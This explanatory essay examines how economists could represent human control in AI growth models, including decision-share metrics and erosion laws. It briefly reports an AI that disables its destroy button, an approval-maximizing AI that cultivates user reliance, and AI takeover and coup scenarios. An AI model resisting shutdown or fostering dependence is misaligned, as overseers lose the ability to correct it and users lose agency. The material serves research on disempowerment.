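# Modeling human control as a state variable or constraint in AI growth models

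## How do growth models weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe?

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output and living standards change over time. Economists have built versions in which AI takes over tasks from workers or speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Some also include a chance that advanced AI kills everyone, so economists can ask how much of that risk a given amount of extra growth would justify.

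Human control is separate from both growth and survival. People could survive the arrival of advanced AI and become very rich, yet still lose their effective influence over the future, an outcome known as disempowerment. A modeler could add control to a growth model in at least three ways. Control could be one part of welfare, traded against consumption at some rate. It could rank above consumption, so that consumption matters only when choosing between plans that do equally well on control. Or the model could rule out any plan that lets control fall below a minimum. Each approach needs a model to start from, and a simple one by the Stanford economist Charles Jones works well because it fits in a few lines and a reader can check its answers by hand.

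In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when society should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but might end humanity. The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

### Planner, objective, state variable, constraint

In Jones's model, a social planner makes the decision. The planner is an imagined decision maker who chooses for everyone to maximize a stated measure of social welfare. This provides a benchmark, showing what the best choice would be if competition and politics did not interfere.

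Growth models calculate welfare from utility, a number for how good a person's life is. In Jones's model, utility depends only on consumption. Its most important property is its curvature, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

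The objective is what the planner maximizes. State variables and constraints are easier to see in a larger model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how spending on computing power leads to automation and then to output. State variables are quantities whose current values carry forward and limit what the planner can choose next. In *GATE*, they include physical capital, computing hardware and software efficiency. Each changes according to an equation called its law of motion. For example, capital rises with new investment and falls as machines wear out. A constraint is a rule that every plan must obey. In *GATE*, consumption plus all types of investment cannot exceed output.

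A model can track a quantity without valuing it for its own sake. The planner in *GATE* tracks the stock of computer hardware but values it only for the consumption it makes possible later. Adding human control as a state variable, even with a careful law of motion, would not change the planner's choices unless control also entered the objective, a constraint or the production of goods.

### One decision: how much AI to use

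Jones's planner chooses a single number, $T$, the years of AI use. Consumption per person starts at $c_0$. While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate $g$, so after $T$ years it reaches

$$c = c_0 e^{gT}.$$

Each year of use also carries a risk δ of ending humanity. The probability that the world survives is

$$S(T) = e^{-\delta T}.$$

If humanity survives, people consume the constant amount $c$ forever. The planner adds up the utility of all $N$ people over all future years, discounts the future at rate ρ, and multiplies by the chance of survival:

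$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot \frac{N}{\rho}\, u(c_0 e^{gT}).$$

The factor $N/\rho$ multiplies everything, so it doesn't affect which $T$ is best. In this model, having more future lives at stake raises the potential losses and gains in the same proportion, because future people lose everything if the world ends and enjoy the higher consumption if it doesn't.

When should the planner stop? Another year of AI use brings a probability δ of losing the utility of being alive, $u(c)$. It also raises consumption by a proportion $g$, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one more unit of consumption. At the best stopping point the cost and the gain are equal, $\delta u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c)$, and rearranging gives the condition on which everything else rests:

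$$v(c) \equiv \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side, $v(c)$, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth that AI brings per unit of risk. For γ of 1 or more, $v$ rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and another percentage point of consumption does less for them. So the planner runs the AI until $v$ reaches $g/\delta$.

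### Why death is zero and a year of life is worth six

An expected value that includes extinction needs a number for being dead. Jones sets it at zero. The choice is free in the sense that only the gap between life and death matters, but once death is zero, being alive has to come out positive or the planner would have no reason to avoid extinction. The standard utility formula fails this test when γ is above 1, because it gives negative numbers at every level of consumption. Jones therefore adds a constant, $\bar u$:

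$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar u + \log c \quad (\gamma = 1).$$

For γ above 1 this constant is also the ceiling on utility, the most that even infinite consumption could deliver.

Jones chooses $\bar u$ using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. A typical American figure is 10 million dollars for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or 250,000 dollars a year. Consumption per person is around 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and Jones sets $v(c_0) = 6$. With today's consumption normalized to 1, $\bar u$ is 6 under logarithmic utility and 7 when γ = 2.

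This procedure applies evidence about small personal risks to the risk of human extinction. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Many people would consider the extinction risk much worse, and Jones notes that this view could justify more caution than his estimates imply.

### What the planner chooses

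Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American rate. With an extinction risk of 1 percent per year of use, $g/\delta$ is 10, and the planner chooses as follows.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use, $T$ | Consumption (today = 1) | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

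In the first row, utility is logarithmic and the value of life is $v(c) = 6 + \log c$, which reaches 10 when $\log c = 4$. That requires a 55-fold rise in consumption, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is $e^{-0.4}$, or about two in three. When γ = 2, the value of life is $v(c) = 7c - 1$, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The two rows differ only in how useful extra wealth is, but the planner's preferred amount of AI is almost nine-tenths lower when γ = 2.

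If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, $g/\delta$ drops to 5. Life is already worth 6, so the planner never uses the AI, whatever the curvature of utility. At 1 percent, the planner with logarithmic utility uses it for 40 years.

The 40-year answer is also less firm than it looks. Expected utility, leaving out the constant $N/\rho$, is 6 with no AI, 6.55 if AI use stops after 20 years, and 6.70 at the 40-year optimum (a utility of 10 times a survival chance of 0.67). The second 20 years thus raise the extinction risk from 18 to 33 percent while raising expected utility by little more than 2 percent. Jones does not report this comparison, which is calculated from his inputs. It implies that a fairly modest additional loss from using AI, if the planner had to count one, could substantially change the optimal length of AI use under logarithmic utility.

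Jones writes that his two risk figures are "completely made up" and chosen to show the tradeoff. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) reports his warning that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. The value of life relative to consumption also changes between his papers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) keeps the value of life at 10 million dollars but updates annual consumption per person to 56,000 dollars, which makes an average remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over the same 40 years, that puts $v$ at 4.5. A logarithmic planner facing the 2 percent risk would then use the AI for five years, at a total extinction risk of nearly 10 percent. With the older consumption figure, the same planner would not use it at all.

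$T$ is the total amount of AI deployment. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the work, summarizes it as an intensity that one can think of as "years of use". In this static model, all the growth and all the danger arrive as soon as the planner chooses $T$. Forty years of AI at full intensity and eighty years at half intensity are the same choice, so the model doesn't determine how fast society should deploy AI in calendar time.

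The simple model also assumes that consumption stays flat if society declines the AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, written for non-economists, allows the economy to grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk. Houlden also looks at pauses.

### A yes-or-no version, with longer lives

Jones builds a second model in which growth without AI continues at 2 percent. The planner makes a yes-or-no choice about using AI, which carries a one-time extinction risk. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the largest extinction risk the planner will accept is 35 percent when utility is close to logarithmic, 4.9 percent when γ = 2 and 1.9 percent when γ = 3.

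Jones then assumes that AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. For γ = 2, the cutoff rises only to 7.1 percent, because utility has an upper bound that it would have approached anyway. For γ of 1 or below, the planner accepts any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones calls this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

Medical progress changes the answer far more than infinite wealth does. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the tolerable extinction risk rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, assuming γ = 2 and 10 percent growth. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, while the utility from extra consumption levels off. If another good is added to the model, where it enters the equations can matter as much as how large it is.

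### Losing control costs nothing

In both models, the planner's total depends only on how much the survivors consume and how likely people are to stay alive. Jones's introduction mentions the fear that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but the equations count only annihilation as a harm. Two futures with the same consumption and life expectancy therefore get identical scores, even if people govern themselves and run their own institutions in one, while in the other AI systems make every consequential decision and people receive the proceeds. The planner would not give up any consumption to move from the second to the first. One can defend this by treating control as purely instrumental. On that view, losing control is bad because it may lead to death or poverty, and a well-chosen δ or $g$ already includes the damage. This position is coherent, but it commits the planner to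 judging a comfortable life without any say in the future to be exactly as good as a comfortable life with one. Jones doesn't argue for that judgment, which follows from his leaving control out of the planner's total.

### Have later models changed this?

Most growth models don't weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe. The planner in Epoch AI's *GATE* maximizes the discounted utility of consumption, with no term for survival. *GATE* models production in much more detail than Jones's model does, including chips, algorithms and a growing range of automated tasks, but its measure of welfare is narrower. Jones's 2025 paper finds that spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year on making AI safer is optimal at his baseline values. The only benefit of that spending in the model is a lower probability of extinction.

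Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get closest to the question of control, because an AI takeover is one of the steps in their model. The first step is whether transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, it may take over the most important decisions. If it does, the outcome depends on whether its goals match human welfare and, if they match at first, whether they remain open to correction. Their best outcome, "cornucopia", requires a takeover because, in their account, slow human decision making would otherwise hold the economy back. They therefore put growth at 1.75 percent a year with people in charge and suggest 20 to 30 percent with AI in charge.

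They measure welfare as

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C(t))\, M(t)\, dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is consumption and $M(t)$ is the probability that humanity is still alive at time $t$. These are Jones's two ingredients again, spread out over time. If the takeover goes well, $M(t)$ stays at 1 and consumption grows faster, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that this future is always strictly better than the one without a takeover. The handover of power is free. This sits oddly with the rest of their paper. They expect a takeover to be irreversible, they count permanent disempowerment as a form of doom, and they list the loss of agency and purpose among the harms that could build up in an automated world. In the calculations, though, such harms matter only by making extinction more likely.

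Their planner is very cautious about extinction itself. With a curvature of 1.5, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the planner accepts an immediate risk of at most 0.28 percent. Under logarithmic utility the figure is 45 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is low in large part because they assign zero utility to bare subsistence as well as to death. Their tables imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's paper. People are already so close to the ceiling on utility that almost no amount of growth can compensate for the risk. Much of the difference between the risks tolerated in the two papers therefore comes from how they value life.

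In the most recent exercise, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 under different assumptions about AI, without a planner. Growth in 2030 is 2.4 percent in their modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one, compared with 2 percent without AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that the framework omits catastrophic risks and political economy. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply growth of 5.3 percent.

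The 10 percent growth that Jones assumed in 2023 falls between the upper two scenarios, so it is high but within the range that economists now model. It is a stronger assumption than it looks, because Jones's growth rate lasts for as long as the AI runs, while the 15.4 percent is a single year's figure. A rough illustration is to apply Jones's model as if each scenario's growth rate did last, with his 1 percent risk unchanged. At 5.4 percent growth, the ratio $g/\delta$ is 5.4, which is below the value of life today, so his planner would use no AI. At 15.4 percent and γ = 2, the planner would use it for about five and a half years and accept an extinction risk of about 5 percent.

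The same trade-off between AI's benefits and catastrophe appears outside growth theory. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rivals racing to build advanced AI, the planner deploys once the expected joint payoff exceeds the expected loss from catastrophe. The planner's rule does not depend on who holds power after a successful deployment.

At least one economist has criticized how these models measure value. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) calls models of growth under existential risk, including Jones's, indispensable. But she argues that an objective made up only of consumption, aggregate utility or survival leaves unspecified much of what would make life good after advanced AI. She includes agency among the things to protect, along with health, security, relationships and meaning. Her framework deliberately contains no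 equations and leaves formalization and measurement for later work, so it doesn't provide a term that could be added to Jones's model.

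## Can human control be expressed as a number?

A planner in a growth model can give weight to human control only if the model includes a quantity that represents it. One simple candidate is the human decision share, $h$, the fraction of consequential decisions that people effectively control. It runs from 0 to 1, and a modeler can set it to 1 today and let it fall as AI makes more of these decisions. However, "consequential" and "effectively" are both hard to measure, and "people" could mean everyone or a very small group.

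### Counting who decides

A crude measure of $h$ is the share of an institution's decisions that people make. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 decisions a month, of which 999 are about shifts and supplies and one is about whether to close the emergency ward. If AI does the scheduling and the board decides about the ward, $h = 0.001$. If the board does the scheduling and AI decides about the ward, $h$ rises to 0.999, though most people would say the board had lost control of the decision that mattered. Weighting decisions by importance fixes this example, but $h$ then depends mostly on the weights, which come from judgments about what matters.

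A simple count of human decisions can also overstate human control, because it includes decisions in which people only follow an AI's script. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets a stricter test, which requires human choices to affect the outcome. For instance, a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and the hospital must then act on the revised version.

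In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview by the American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Both measures have the advantage of being observable, but a falling override rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking.

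The opposite mistake is to treat every delegated decision as lost. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights, but could switch it off next week, has delegated a task without losing control, so $h$ should still count the lights as human-controlled. This makes sense, but $h$ then depends on what would happen if people objected, rather than on who acted, and nobody can observe that until someone objects.

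*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise under this definition, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company can lose control of daily operations while its board still sets the strategy. And people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper gives the example of AI-generated fake evidence overwhelming the courts. A modeler therefore can't calculate $h$ as what remains after subtracting the decisions that AI makes.

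The present level of control also differs from the chance of keeping it. Sienicki and Sienicki write $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ for people's effective influence at time $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q_{\text{agency}}$ for the probability that people avoid permanently losing their agency, given some hazardous process involving AI. The decision share $h$ corresponds to $H$. A country under a short emergency government could have a low $H$ and a high $Q$, while one that still makes its own decisions but has let its expertise lapse could have a high $H$ and a low $Q$. Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim to have calibrated their scale, and they leave open how influence is distributed among people.

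### Ranks and differences

Even a well-defined $h$ might not support all the arithmetic a growth model needs. An ordinal measure only ranks things. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz (8) scratches quartz (7), and quartz scratches feldspar (6), but the equal steps don't represent equal differences in hardness. In a cardinal measure, such as temperature in degrees, the differences are meaningful too.

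A planner who adds control to utility needs a cardinal measure of control. Suppose a plan raises the utility of consumption by 0.15 and lowers control, $h$, from 1 to 0.9. If the planner adds $h$ to utility one for one, the plan produces a net gain of 0.05. If the planner adds $h^2$ instead, control falls from 1 to 0.81 and the plan produces a net loss of 0.04. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and rank situations in the same order. Someone who knows only which situations involve more control therefore has no reason to prefer either scale, and the decision depends on the modeler's arbitrary choice.

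A planner who puts control first, or who only requires it to stay above a certain level, would make the same choices on both scales, at least when outcomes are certain. But if the planner averages over uncertain outcomes, a cardinal measure is still needed.

A related problem arose decades ago in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that seem reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen and others took the theorem to show that rankings carry too little information for satisfactory social choices. The field also offers a way to describe control without measuring how much anyone values it.

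### Who can force a decision?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions: the distribution of these coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

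They also describe three ways AI erodes human agency. People can lose their place in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain a place (enfranchisement), or AI systems can shape the options people choose from (agenda control).

A hypothetical committee of three people and two AI systems illustrates how the metrics behave. At first the AI systems only advise, and two of the three human votes carry a motion. Then the AI systems get votes, so a motion needs three votes out of five. Finally, a third AI system takes over one person's seat. The table gives each metric as a count out of the 32 groups that five members can form.

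| | AI advises | AI votes | AI takes a third seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 3 people | 3 people, 2 AI | 2 people, 3 AI |
| Decisive coalitions | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Decisive coalitions that include a given person | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Decisive coalitions that include a given AI system | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Size of a minimal coalition | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of minimal coalitions | 3 | 10 | 10 |
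| Minimal coalitions made up only of people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal coalitions made up only of AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average human share of a minimal coalition | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The total number of decisive coalitions is useless for measuring human control. Under majority rule with an odd number of votes, exactly one side of every split wins, so half of all groups are decisive no matter who sits on the committee. The number of decisive coalitions that include a particular member is more informative. An adviser without a vote belongs to 8 of the 16 decisive coalitions, because adding the adviser to a group never changes whether it wins. Giving the adviser a vote raises that number to 11.

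Coalition size alone could mislead a reader. It rises from two to three when the AI systems get their votes, which looks like broader participation even though the people lose power. At first, any two people could carry a motion on their own, but now all three must agree to carry one without AI support. Composition reflects both this change and the more serious one in the last column, where the AI systems can act without any human support and the people need AI support to act at all.

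The average human share of a minimal coalition runs from 0 to 1 and is exact as a count, but equal drops in it aren't necessarily equal losses of control, so it is a poor choice of $h$ for an additive term. It drops by 40 points in the first step and only 20 in the second, yet many people would consider the second step worse because it lets AI govern alone. The three metrics can also move in different directions, and combining them into one number would require weights that aren't in the model.

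Another difficulty is that some votes go together. If both AI systems in the middle column run on the same underlying model and always vote alike, they lose only when all three people oppose them. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the pair gets its way seven times out of eight. Any one person does so five times out of eight, down from six before the AI systems had votes. A list of coalitions doesn't show which votes go together. It also matters who owns the systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in successive rounds, includes the example of people delegating more and more decisions to AI tools from the same two companies, which raises the influence of the companies' owners.

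An AI system could gain control of the agenda without changing any entry in the table. Suppose that only the people vote, as at the start, but an AI system picks which three of twenty proposals reach the meeting. The people have lost the power to adopt the other seventeen. An analyst could include that loss in the model only if they knew what the seventeen were. Boudreaux tells RAND that losing control this way would be practically invisible, since people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded.

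Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state for the process in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition might consist of one AI system. But taken literally, the condition would also hold for a human dictator, or for five people who can act only by unanimous agreement. It describes how concentrated or rigid decision-making has become, so the composition metric is needed to determine whether people or AI systems hold the power.

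### How many goals can people reach?

One can also measure what people are able to bring about, whoever formally decides. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines such a measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) then derives most of the measure's form from explicit axioms. The measure evaluates how well people could attain each of a wide range of goals they might have, so it doesn't require anyone to know what they actually want.

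The later version has four steps. The first takes a person $i$, a possible goal $g$ and the current state of the world $s$. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The person's capability is

$$C_{i,g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the goal holds in } s,\\ d\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,C_{i,g}(s')\,] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen and $d$, between 0 and 1, discounts for delay. If the world reaches a final state without the goal, $C$ is 0. Capability is thus a discounted probability of success, given how the person, other people and the AI behave.

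The second step combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power, measured in bits:

$$I_i(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_{i,g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Someone who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, so two goals give one bit and four give two. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that can be reached reliably. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, where each of the four possible outcomes can be reached with probability $\tfrac12$, gives $\log_2(4 \times (\tfrac12)^2) = 0$ bits.

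The third step adds up over people, and the fourth over time and uncertainty:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i(s)}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} D^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\omega}\Big].$$

$P$ is the population's power at one moment and $L$ its long-term power from time $t$ on, with $u$ running over all later times. The remaining symbols are value judgments. A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful people, a larger $\eta$ to the periods in which people have least power, and a larger $\omega$ penalizes uncertainty more. $D$ discounts the future. (In the original notation $h$ is a person, $\gamma$ marks both discount factors and $\rho$ takes the place of $\omega$.)

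In the third step, Heitzig and Potham derive these functions from four requirements. First, a person whose power is the same in two situations must not affect which of the two ranks higher, so $P$ depends on a sum with one term per person. Second, delaying everyone's goals equally must not change any ranking. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, and only linear and exponential functions preserve all rankings when that happens. Third, shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total, which rules out linear functions and growing exponentials and leaves $-2^{-\xi I}$. Fourth, a single person's power in two unrelated situations must add up, which produces the outer logarithm.

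The axioms do not determine the value of $\xi$, and Heitzig and Potham describe the formula for capability as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form that works.

The additivity requirement makes each additional bit equivalent to one more independent yes-or-no choice, so differences are meaningful and the measure is cardinal in that sense. Counting options can't establish whether going from one bit to two is worth as much to people as going from ten to eleven, which is a question about welfare. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham called their logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" because they applied another transformation after it. But a modeler who added $P$ to a utility function would be relying heavily on the logarithm.

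The measure handles revocable delegation well. If an AI reliably does what a person asks, the person can reach more goals and so has more power, even if they carry out few of the steps themselves. But the measure counts goals without weighting them by importance. If the list of goals includes every product in a shop, someone who can have any one of 1,000 products has about 10 bits of power, while someone who can choose between war and peace has only one bit. Because money also buys options, $P$ could rise with consumption in a growth model even as people lost their say over collective decisions, and adding $P$ to utility would partly count consumption twice.

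Heitzig and Potham analyze a simple model in which an AI has a pause button and a destroy button. They find that an AI pursuing their objective would usually disable the destroy button, because people who destroyed a helpful AI would permanently lose the power it gave them. By their measure, this is a gain in human control, although many people would call it a loss.

So far the measure has worked in small settings. In a grid world with one person behind a locked door, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Computing the same quantity for a national economy would need a model of how people pursue every goal on the list, and of what would happen when they did.

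### Control held by a few people

The decision share $h$ does not measure which people are in control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by the research organization Forethought on how small groups could seize power, describes a scenario in which a head of state pushes for military AI systems that put the leader's commands first, and AI workers replace anyone who strikes or resists. A person still makes every important decision, so $h$ stays at 1. The coalition metrics would change a great deal, because the minimal coalition shrinks to one member.

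$P$ also falls when power is concentrated. With ten people and $\xi = 1$, if each person has four options, or two bits of power, $P$ is $-\log_2 2.5$, about $-1.3$. If one person has about a million options (20 bits) and the other nine have no choice, average power is still two bits, but $P$ falls to about $-3.2$. $P$ can be negative because it measures a shortfall of power. It also falls by one bit whenever the population doubles and everyone's options stay the same, which would be awkward in a model with a growing population.

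The strength of this protection depends on $\xi$. At $\xi = 1$, taking away one person's last yes-or-no choice outweighs any gain to one other person who started with the same power. But gains to two such people can outweigh the loss if each goes from two options to more than four. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to $k$ others can never compensate for the loss if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting one person against gains to everyone else in a world of eight billion people would require a $\xi$ of about 33, and the least powerful people would then almost entirely determine the result.

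### When two situations have no ranking

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, observes that power need not reduce to one number. A wealthy but housebound person and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage the other lacks. The comparison is clear only when one person can bring about every future the other can, and more. That person is at least as powerful whatever either of them wants, and every reasonable measure will give the same ranking. In all other cases, a ranking needs an extra input, such as a utility function, and measures with different inputs can disagree.

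Oberman also counts only what people can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI says. This follows the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person with a kind master is still not free. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate what people can attain given how the AI is expected to behave, so reliable help from the AI increases their measure of human power. The two approaches would give quite different results for people who depend comfortably on a benevolent AI, which is close to the case Jones's model leaves out.

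In practice, people are likely to gain some kinds of control and lose others. Boudreaux tells RAND that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. A society could gain personal abilities like these while losing control over collective decisions, and whether it had more control overall would depend on how much weight each kind gets. A modeler who uses a single $h$ has to assume those weights. Treating a fall from 1 to 0.9 as the same loss as a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is another assumption. Setting $h = 1$ today only sets a baseline for measuring later losses, since people don't control everything now and don't share the control they have equally.

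## How does control change as AI is deployed?

A planner who cares about the human decision share $h$ needs to know how using AI this year affects the control people will have next year. A law of motion describes this by giving the rate at which $h$ changes, based on the current values of $h$ and deployment intensity $a$, which runs from 0 (no AI use) to 1 (full use). The choice of law determines whether people can regain control and whether a slower rollout preserves more of it. Nobody has estimated such a law for $h$, so the numbers in the worked examples are assumptions.

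### Simple erosion

Suppose that each year of full AI use costs people a fixed proportion κ of the decisions they still control, and that lower intensity costs them proportionally less:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\kappa a h.$$

Deployment $T$ is intensity added up over time, so if $h$ starts at 1, the solution is

$$h = e^{-\kappa T}.$$

With an erosion rate of 5 percent, control halves after about 14 years of full use. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years, which leaves people with 13.5 percent of consequential decisions. When γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years and people keep 80 percent. The planner ignores $h$ in both cases, so people keep more control in the second case only because extra consumption loses its value sooner.

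Consumption and control now both depend on $T$ alone, so one fixes the other:

$$h = \left(\frac{c}{c_0}\right)^{-\kappa/g}.$$

At 10 percent growth and 5 percent erosion, the exponent is −½, so human control halves each time consumption quadruples. The planner can't improve this tradeoff by choosing a different $T$. Only a lower ratio $\kappa/g$ would help, for example through a rule that slows the handover of decisions more than it slows growth.

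Under proportional erosion, human control falls fastest at the start, by 4.9 percentage points in the first year and 0.7 in the fortieth. This is plausible if AI takes over the easy decisions first and people defend the rest harder, but not if each loss makes the next one easier. Proportional erosion fits naturally with Jones's static model because in both, only total deployment matters, not its pace.

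### Why would people lose control?

κ could be positive because AI systems seize decisions by force or deception, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. In their account, economies and states serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Workers earn about 60 percent of American GDP and consumers spend about 70 percent of it, so companies have to please them, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to care about wage earners. If AI replaces human labor, these systems no longer need people. Much of the deliberate steering then becomes less effective too, since employers have little reason to give in to a strike by workers they don't need.

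Competition can drive this process even if nobody wants the result. For example, two shipping companies might each have a human manager approve every large contract, though an AI system could approve them in seconds and get slightly better terms. If one company replaces its manager with the AI, it wins business from the other, which then has to do the same. The owners of both might have preferred that people across the industry keep approving contracts, but neither could ensure that alone. Each company keeps the savings from its own decision but shares the loss of human control with everyone else.

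Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures to replace people with AI. Companies can copy AI systems for the price of computing power, while human experts take years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few equivalent costs for AI. People have less reason to learn a job they expect AI to take, so human skills can decline before any automation happens.

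This account implies that κ depends on competition as well as technology. The planner in Jones's model chooses how much AI society uses, but companies and governments choose what to hand over to it. Fierce competition would erode control more for the same amount of AI use. A planner who could require human approval in every company at once might lower κ, which no single company could do.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich because they own capital or receive government payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. Jones's model with simple erosion added describes this case, with $c$ rising as $h$ falls. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. Jones's model can produce that outcome only if a modeler also lets low control reduce consumption.

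The argument covers causes but includes no rates. One objection is that people would still own the AI-run companies and could give them orders. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, so owners might have wealth but little influence. They also expect losses of control to spread, as companies that no longer need workers use their money to influence laws and public opinion. If so, κ would rise as $h$ falls, and simple erosion would understate the later losses.

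### Erosion with recovery

People sometimes take decisions back. A hospital can retrain its doctors, and a legislature can return a power from an automated agency to elected officials. If people regain a proportion $r$ of their lost control each year, the law becomes

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\kappa a h + r(1-h).$$

Control stops changing when the losses equal the gains, at

$$h^* = \frac{r}{r+\kappa a}.$$

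With κ at 5 percent and $r$ at 2 percent, control settles at 29 percent under full AI use and at 44 percent under half use. If society stops using AI altogether, the gap between current and full control halves every 35 years. The pace of AI use now matters too. People are left with 33 percent of decisions after forty years at full intensity, but 46 percent after eighty years at half intensity. This difference becomes important when a planner has to keep control above a minimum.

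Oberman uses the same equation in discrete steps. His state variable is reliance, the fraction of a person's behavior that follows an AI's advice, which grows with use and fades with disuse. If $h$ is one minus reliance, his two rates correspond to $\kappa a$ and $r$. He calls the equation "deliberately a caricature", but unlike the version with a constant $\kappa$, it lets the AI's messages affect how fast reliance grows, because flattering or habit-forming advice builds more of it. In his worked example, an AI that maximizes user approval has no reason to cultivate reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but it does in sessions of sixteen. The erosion rate could therefore jump because a company lengthened its product's memory, even if the AI became no more capable.

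One way to model recovery is to add a term for interventions such as education, as *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) does in its equation for human cognitive capacity. The term adds the same amount each period, however much capacity people have lost, so capacity never falls to zero even if people hand every task to AI.

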